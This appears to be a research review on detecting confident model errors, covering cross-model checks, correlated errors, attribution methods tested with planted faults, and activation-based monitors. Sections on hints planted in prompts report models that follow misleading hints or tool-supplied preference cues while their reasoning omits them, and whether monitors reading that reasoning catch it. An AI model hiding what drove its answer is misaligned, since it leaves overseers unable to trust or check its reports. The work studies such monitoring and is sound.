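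Many of the confident errors recurred across different prompts. Each participant who tested GPT-4.1 wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions all of them found high agreement among the model's answers and few or no correct ones. Ding found that a few of these questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

Some of the agreement came from the models' preferences for certain answer letters rather than from the scientific content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same content on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models avoided the letter D regardless of where the right answer was. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this false agreement without requiring more samples.

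GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was not trained to reason at length before answering, so the 48% is not a reliable estimate for current models. Ding also ran a small test with newer models from Anthropic, drawing ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Both models have since been superseded, but the gap between them suggests that an agreement threshold suited to one model may not suit another from the same company.

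### A second model reads the answer

A second model has its own representation of the question, so the proof about inputs that share a representation does not apply to it unless it confuses the same inputs. In the method of Gorbett and Jana, the second model, or reader, writes no answer of its own but gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) of the first model's answer. For an answer y of T tokens to a question x, the *cross-model perplexity* is

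CMP = exp( −(1/T) × Σ_t log p_v(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) )

where p_v is the second model's probability. If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.1. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, and the program flags the answer. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the reader, Qwen2.5-7B, finds "1942" improbable.

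The method's mean AUROC of 0.73 on *MMLU* covers 15 pairs of models and hides large differences. When Qwen-7B read the answers of OLMo-7B, it was 0.90, against 0.50 for OLMo-7B's own entropy. Cross-model perplexity lost in three pairs:

| First model | Reader | Cross-model perplexity | First model's own entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 |
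| Qwen-0.5B | Llama-1B | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The second model's perplexity did worse on *TriviaQA*, a set of trivia questions, when the models also received a passage to read. It scored 0.66 on average, against 0.73 for the first model's own entropy. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers, perplexity scored 0.42 against 0.85, so high perplexity pointed slightly towards correct answers. Shared gaps in knowledge can make the measure unreliable, and so can differences in wording, since the second model may give a correct answer a low probability only because it would have phrased it differently.

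The method was also compared with methods that need more computation, on pairs in which the reader was at least five percentage points more accurate than the first model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Mean AUROC | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
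| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model asked if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Comparing the first model's answer with the second model's did at least as well as cross-model perplexity on every test. The 0.90 on GSM8K is less impressive because some of the second models solved 90% of the problems while the first models solved as few as 5%, so a disagreement nearly always meant that the first model was wrong. Anyone who can run the better model on every question could just use its answers. Cross-model perplexity takes less compute because the second model generates nothing, and on MMLU it worked about as well between models of similar ability as between a weak model and a strong one.

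All the models in this study had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, and the reader was always at least as accurate as the other model. The results therefore don't show whether the method would catch the errors of a leading model, for which a more accurate reader may not exist.

### How often models make the same mistake

Comparing two models cannot reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. Ding compared the wrong answers of GPT-4.1 with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about a third expected by chance. For Sonnet 4.6 it was 10 of 14. For Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which was not a statistically significant increase over the 27% expected by chance. Most of the shared wrong answers also had high agreement among samples from each model,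 so neither test would have flagged them.

This result is only suggestive because there were so few questions, but larger studies suggest the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98% of them.

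*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on the loss. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The study used nine language models as judges. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

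Models can make correlated errors without sharing a misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But an event that nobody could foresee makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. On multiple-choice tests, a preference for certain answer letters can also distort the results. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this preference was the largest pattern, beyond overall skill, in the errors of 24 models, and that it came mainly from one very small model.

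*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports the broadest 2026 measurement of leading models. It covers 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. In a subset of 15 models tested on a mix of tasks, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within the same family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Changing providers thus removed only a small part of the correlation.

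Chen also counted how often every model failed at once. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. Pairwise correlations cannot determine this number, as a small example shows. Suppose there are four equally common types of question and three models, A, B and C:

| Type of question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
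|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A only | A and B |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
| 4 | C only | B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

The format of the questions also mattered. Chen found no question that every model missed when GPQA was given with its four options. When 79 of the same questions were given without the options, all the models missed the same 10, or 12.7%. A large group of models will usually include one that picks the right letter by luck, so multiple-choice tests can understate how often models fail together in ordinary use.

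These counts are small, and some of the failures may be grading errors. The best model got only 84% of the mathematics problems right, which seems low for models of that generation. Chen also recorded only whether answers were wrong, not whether they were the same. When all the models fail but give different answers, their disagreement is a usable warning.

### Choosing a second model

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how the second model's accuracy and its independence combine. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and they accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If r is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

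p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%, both would accept 0.5% of them if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2.5%. The second model then accepts a quarter of the false claims that the first accepted, five times its usual rate. Its overall accuracy therefore overstates how well it will catch the first model's errors.

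The researchers tested 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, mostly by using probes to read the models' judgments from their activations. On average, the less accurate model in a pair disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the models come from different families.

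Results from *HACK* are more encouraging. When two models both knew a fact, they rarely got the same questions wrong, and the overlap between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16. A second model may therefore be good at catching errors about facts that both models know, but much worse at catching a mistake that both learned from similar text. Most errors that models make confidently on hard questions are probably closer to the second kind.

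Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested a way to find errors shared by two models without using labelled answers. They gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check found between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models' text outputs accepted, depending on the dataset. It cannot find cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

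In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how models write by compressing two models' responses to the same prompts, first separately and then joined. If joining them saves a lot of space, the two texts share many patterns. They then removed the part of the result that scrambled versions of the texts could explain. Among 38 models, pairs that wrote more differently by this measure tended to give the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, although the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for writing differently by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

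Such measures can narrow the choice of a second model, but its value as a check depends on how often it rejects the first model's actual mistakes. Measuring that requires someone to find and label a set of those mistakes, and the result may not hold for a different subject. When every available model tends to make the same mistake, the check has to come from something other than a language model. For example, a program can look up the cited article in the legal code without relying on what the models learned about it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better models or grounding answers in sources, rather than a larger vote.

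## Planted-fault experiments on showing which inputs drove an output

A second model may repeat the first model's mistake, but a person who sees which parts of the input drove an answer can sometimes tell that something is wrong without knowing the right answer. For example, a radiologist who sees a hospital tag highlighted on an X-ray can suspect a problem even if the model is fully confident and contains no information about its error.

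Two early successes made the idea popular. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues chose training photographs that would make a classifier recognise wolves by the snow behind them, then used their method, LIME, to show that it did. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues found a fault that nobody had planted, in a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag on many of the horse pictures. Snow and tags are *spurious signals*, features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites an example from medicine, a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

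Successes like these don't show how often attribution misses a fault, because people seldom learn about the faults they missed. Researchers therefore plant faults. They then know what a good attribution should show and can check whether it does.

### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

A classifier computes a score F(x) for a class from the pixels x₁, x₂, … of an image. The simplest attribution method, the *gradient map*, gives pixel i the value

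|∂F(x) / ∂x_i|

which is how fast the score changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients over many copies of the image with a little random noise added, 50 copies in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

A gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters, because the score may already have levelled off. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄, often all black, to the actual image:

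IG_i(x) = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image.

Suppose a model judges from a hand X-ray whether a child has reached puberty. It uses only the brightness t of a hospital tag and a measure b of bone growth, and its score for "pre-puberty" is min(1, 2t) + 0.3b. Both t and b are 1 in this image and 0 in the baseline.

| | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
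|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0 | 1.0 |
| Bone | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The gradient map leaves the tag blank because the first term has reached its maximum, so making the tag slightly darker doesn't change the score. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from the baseline. For the tag, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, which averages 1. Because the method is complete, its two values add up to 1.3, the full difference from the baseline score. Integrated gradients does better here, but Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that on some other models it misses a tag that the plain gradient would reveal.

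### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In an early planted-fault test, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a picture of sky and every dog onto a picture of a bamboo forest. The resulting network labelled pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

The researchers then ran 15 attribution methods and compared each method's heat map with an ideal map that attributed the output entirely to the background. They measured the match with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. When the ideal map allowed for how each method renders an empty background, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

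These maps helped people less than one might expect from the scores. Fifty-four participants played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heat maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants reported that the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

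The planted fault involved the background, which is large and visible, and the experimenters knew to look for it. An engineer who receives a model from someone else doesn't know whether it has a fault or what kind to look for.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 experiment to reflect that engineer's situation. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, or a blur over the background. In the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag on every pre-puberty X-ray.

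To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to another class. The *spurious score* is the share of these images that switch to the class with the planted signal. If adding the tag switches 90 out of 100 such X-rays to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score stayed below 0.1 for every signal and class.

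They then compared heat maps in three ways, again using structural similarity:

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Faulty model on images with the signal, against an ideal map of the signal alone | The map reveals the fault |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound models, both on clean images | The faulty model looks normal |
| False alarm | Faulty and sound models, both on images with the signal | The sound model looks faulty |

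*Guided backpropagation* is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative contributions as the gradient passes back through the network.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
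| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The researchers read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that scale, all four methods marked the tag reasonably well when it was in the image, but they also marked it when the model did not use it. Maps from the sound bone-age model scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal map of the tag. In the dog-breed task, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the sound model and 0.71 for the faulty one, so a bright tag on that map was not evidence of a fault.

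Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, on clean images, the maps do not reveal that the model relies on a tag. Only guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 supports this directly. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, so the faulty model's maps looked rather different from the sound model's. The conclusion is probably still right in practice, because a map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight the tag, and the engineer has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with. Two sound models might also produce different maps.

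All four methods failed on the blur even when it was in the image. A heat map shows only where a model is sensitive, so a highlighted background could mean the model responds to the objects there or to their sharpness. The size of this failure is uncertain because an appendix table lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce heat maps. *Concept activation* (TCAV) starts from example images of a concept the user names, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", and measures how sensitive a class score is to that concept. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers named them, but not the blur. The scores for ordinary clinical concepts did not reveal the fault. *Training-point ranking* lists the training images that most affected the model's result on a given test image. For a tagged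 X-ray, the top of the list contained more tagged images when the model was faulty. More of the listed images also belonged to the correct class, which an engineer could easily take as a good sign.

### Two hundred people judge the models

To find out whether people could use these explanations, the researchers asked 200 participants to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. They told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

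| Participants saw | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. All three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw training-point rankings also gave the sound model a 3. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model. Participants who received a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one.

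About a quarter of the participants had no familiarity with machine learning, and only 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field. Specialists who know the task might do better, and tests with clinicians provide more direct evidence on whether they do.

### Knowing where to look

According to Adebayo and colleagues, a heat map can expose a fault only if the engineer inspects an image that contains the spurious signal, asks for the map of the class tied to that signal, and recognises the highlighted feature as irrelevant. The first condition alone can be hard to meet. If one X-ray in 50 carries the spurious tag, an engineer who looks at 20 random maps has a 67% chance of missing it. With 150 maps the chance falls to about 5%, but she then has to notice a few odd maps among many normal ones.

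The results for the tag support using attribution to confirm a suspicion, but an engineer who suspects a specific feature has a better test. She can paste the tag onto 100 X-rays and count how many diagnoses change, which is how the researchers established that their models were faulty. This test shows directly whether the tag affects the output, whereas a heat map may highlight a tag that the model ignores. Heat maps are more useful when a feature is hard to add or remove cleanly, or when the engineer suspects only that something outside the bones matters.

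A program can also compare explanations over many images, so nobody has to guess the fault beforehand. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heat maps by similarity, and a person then inspected the groups instead of thousands of single maps. A related method, ACE, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and tests each group as a concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step on their planted faults, it separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of examples, though that might still be enough to form a group that a person would notice. The step did not work for the stripe or for the blur, which offered no segment to find.

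### Hints planted in a prompt

For language models, a hint that points to a wrong answer plays the same role as the hospital tag. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added line, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. Many current models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought* (CoT), before they answer. If that text mentions the hint, it serves as an attribution without a heat map, and a reader can discount the answer.

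Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a version of this test in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Reasoning models may still disclose such influences more often than earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three reasoning models described them much more reliably than ordinary models, including GPT-4o.

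Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. A second classifier, which first searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models, often disagreed with the judge:

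| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because the second classifier counts any mention of the professor, while the judge counts only reasoning that relied on the opinion. In a companion analysis, Young (2026) got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% from three classifiers on the same texts. For DeepSeek-R1, the judge's figure was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% from the earlier study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the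 difference. Any single rate therefore depends on the model, the hint and the judge.

These rates also make the reader's task look easier than it is. The judge was told which hint to look for, like the participants Adebayo and colleagues warned. A reader who doesn't suspect a hint may have to notice one passing remark in thousands of words of reasoning.

### Readers who see only the answer

A user may see the answer without the reasoning, and the answer usually omits the hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

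| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. Some matches may be accidental, since the keywords included "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which also occur in ordinary reasoning. Accidental matches would inflate the reasoning counts more than the answer counts, because the reasoning texts are much longer. Still, the gap between 88% and 33% is probably too large for accidental matches to explain all of it.

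Models that work as agents can also pick up influences from emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, planted information about a user's preferences, such as political views, in 5,000 prompts. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers measured how often the answer followed the preference while the reasoning recorded no decision to do so:

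unrecorded influence = following rate × (1 − share of those cases in which the reasoning records the decision)

If a model follows the preference in 50% of cases and records the decision in 40% of those, the result is 30%.

All 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Seeing the reasoning helped GPT-5.6-Luna detect the preference's influence in the transcripts only when the preference was in the user's message.

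Some of the unrecorded influence may be coincidence. Each scenario has two sides, so an answer can match the user's preference by chance, and the answers matched it in only 43% to 58% of cases. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the planted information, which rules out fixed opinions better than it rules out chance.

Models are more likely to mention a hint when they have to work to use it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) hid hints in arithmetic expressions and other puzzles that a model had to decode. The 11 models seldom followed such a hint without mentioning it, and they tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it silently. Nobody had told them to conceal anything, so this doesn't show what a model would do if it had a reason to conceal its use of a hint.

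In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happens inside a network, so an account may be accurate but incomplete. For some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that the hint test marked as unfaithful passed other tests of faithfulness. The objection weakens any claim that models conceal their reasons, but it matters less to a user who needs a warning, because an accurate account that leaves out the misleading hint doesn't provide one. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mention hints far more often when they can use more computation, so some of the missing warnings may be recoverable.

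### Tracing an answer to its sources

A program can remove parts of the source material and measure the effect on a model's answer, rather than rely on what the model writes about its sources. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach for models that answer from documents. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.10 without sentence A and 0.88 without sentence B. ContextCite uses the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for the full text, −2.2 without A and 2.0 without B. Sentence A therefore contributes 4.4 to the logit and sentence B only 0.2.

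Removing sentences one at a time requires one run per sentence. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences, records the logit of the original answer each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences remain. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for long texts by using a search to narrow down the responsible passages. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's written reasoning, to find which parts of it led to the final answer.

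A sentence can cause a model's answer without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, while ContextCite should point to the misread sentence. The reader can then check whether that sentence supports the answer, even without suspecting a particular fault. A program can also do this check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that language models became much better at verifying their own statements when given the sentences ContextCite identified. The method also consistently located planted text that attackers might use to control a model's answer. Readers can probably recognise such text as out of place more easily than a blur on an X-ray.

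The method's scores are hard to interpret when the model has already learned a document's contents in training. Removing the relevant passage then changes little, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four tracing methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, on models before and after training them on some of the relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the passage rankings from before and after training had an overlap score of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Two random rankings of six passages, the number in the researchers' own dataset, would score about 0.33.

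Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as errors because the passage supports the answer in both cases. Whether they are errors depends on what attribution is for. If the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly describes what caused the answer. But it can mislead a reader who takes a missing source as a sign of fabrication, because a well-known fact also appears to have no source. None of the four methods the researchers tested produced scores that could separate passages the model had learned in training from passages that were new to it.

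Running the question again without any documents would show whether the model gives the same answer from memory, but not whether its memory is right.

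## Experiments with monitors that read a model's internal features

A model's activations may contain information about an error that its output doesn't, so a monitor that reads them could flag an error the model makes with full confidence. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers in every layer, but a user sees only the resulting word. In Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, however, the model's output probabilities already contained most of the information that a probe could find, so a monitor's score means little without a comparison with the output.

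### Training a probe on right and wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, built probes for questions about companies' financial filings. Each question asks for a number, such as a growth rate, so a program can grade the answers. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers about 6,100 questions, writing out its reasoning, and the program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, the program records the activations at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. It averages them over all the tokens of the answer to get a list of numbers, h̄.
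3. It fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score m is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.
4. It tests the probe on questions about filings that were not in the training set.

The score is

m = σ(w · h̄ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of 1 and 3, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −0.5. Then w · h̄ + b = 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5 and m = 0.18, so the answer would be near the top of a list for review. The model computes the activations anyway, so scoring an answer takes almost no extra computation.

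A monitor's performance depends on which layer it reads. In Wang's tests, AUROC rose from about 0.67–0.70 at the input to the first layer to 0.76–0.79 two-thirds of the way through the model, then levelled off. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing a layer by giving a small attention network the activations from every layer at the last token of the answer. Across five models, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.001 below to 0.026 above that of a last-layer linear probe trained on the same answers.

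### Measuring distance from successful runs

A probe needs labelled errors. The monitor in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) needs only examples of success. It watches an agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, and records the activations just before each action. From successful runs it computes the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of each of the d activations. The score of step t is

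z_t = √[ (1/d) × Σ_i ((h_{t,i} − μ_i) / σ_i)² ]

This score resembles the Mahalanobis distance but ignores correlations between activations. If four activations lie 1, 1, 1 and 5 standard deviations from their means, the score is √(28/4) = 2.6. Each run gets the score of its highest-scoring step, and the monitor flags runs that score higher than 90% of the successful ones. The method relies on failing runs having unusual activations, so it misses failures with normal activations and flags successes with unusual ones.

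### Splitting activations into features

Neither design shows what the monitor has found. A sparse autoencoder can help by rebuilding the activations h from a large dictionary of directions d_i, of which it may use only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + Σ_i a_i d_i, with most a_i equal to 0

Researchers examine the inputs that make a particular a_i large and, if those inputs have something in common, name the feature after it. Ferrando and colleagues, cited by Suresh and colleagues, found features that correspond to entities the model knows and entities it doesn't know. A monitor could flag an answer when the feature for unknown entities is active on the name in the question. This should help catch made-up facts about obscure people, but probably not the false birthplace of Barack Obama, because the model knows his name.

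No single feature detected agent failures well. Naagarajan and Streif trained 18 sparse autoencoders and found almost no feature that was active in failing steps and inactive in successful ones. In the four cases they list, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for the distance over all activations. They conclude that a monitor should use all the activations. But they trained the autoencoders only on successful steps, so features specific to failure may never have formed.

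### Probes compared with output confidence

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven models 500 trivia questions and compared probes with output confidence, the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer:

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.58 | 0.58 |
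| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Confidence did better than the probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though each probe was scored at the best of five positions in the answer. The largest gap was 0.10 according to the paper's table, though its text gives 0.157.

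The probe's advantage is that it can give a warning before the model produces its first word. In Pythia-1.4B, its AUROC was 0.66 at that point and 0.58 four tokens later. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.63 to 0.60. The p-values were 0.012 and 0.038, but neither is significant after a standard correction for testing seven models, which would require the smallest to be below about 0.007. The model's probabilities for the first word are also available before it produces that word, but Roy and colleagues did not test whether those probabilities give the same warning.

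A broader comparison favours probes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four main models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It grouped the detectors by whether they need only the text, the text and token probabilities, or both of those and the activations. The group averages were close, at about 0.66 for all three on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.61, 0.65 and 0.65, in that order, on Qwen3-8B. But the group with access to activations included both good and bad methods, and their scores on Llama 3.2 3B ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

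The table gives AUROC for four detectors on Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on the activations of labelled answers. MIND is also trained on activations, but without such labels.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SAPLMA | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
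| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Summaries | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| University-level theorems | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Programming | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Tool calls | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Across all four models and eight kinds of task, SAPLMA beat perplexity in 27 of 32 combinations. A detector that uses activations had the top score in 25 of the 32. The exceptions were mostly in mathematics, programming and multilingual questions. For example, on multilingual questions with Llama 3.2 3B, a method that compares sampled answers scored 0.80, while the best activation-based method scored 0.75.

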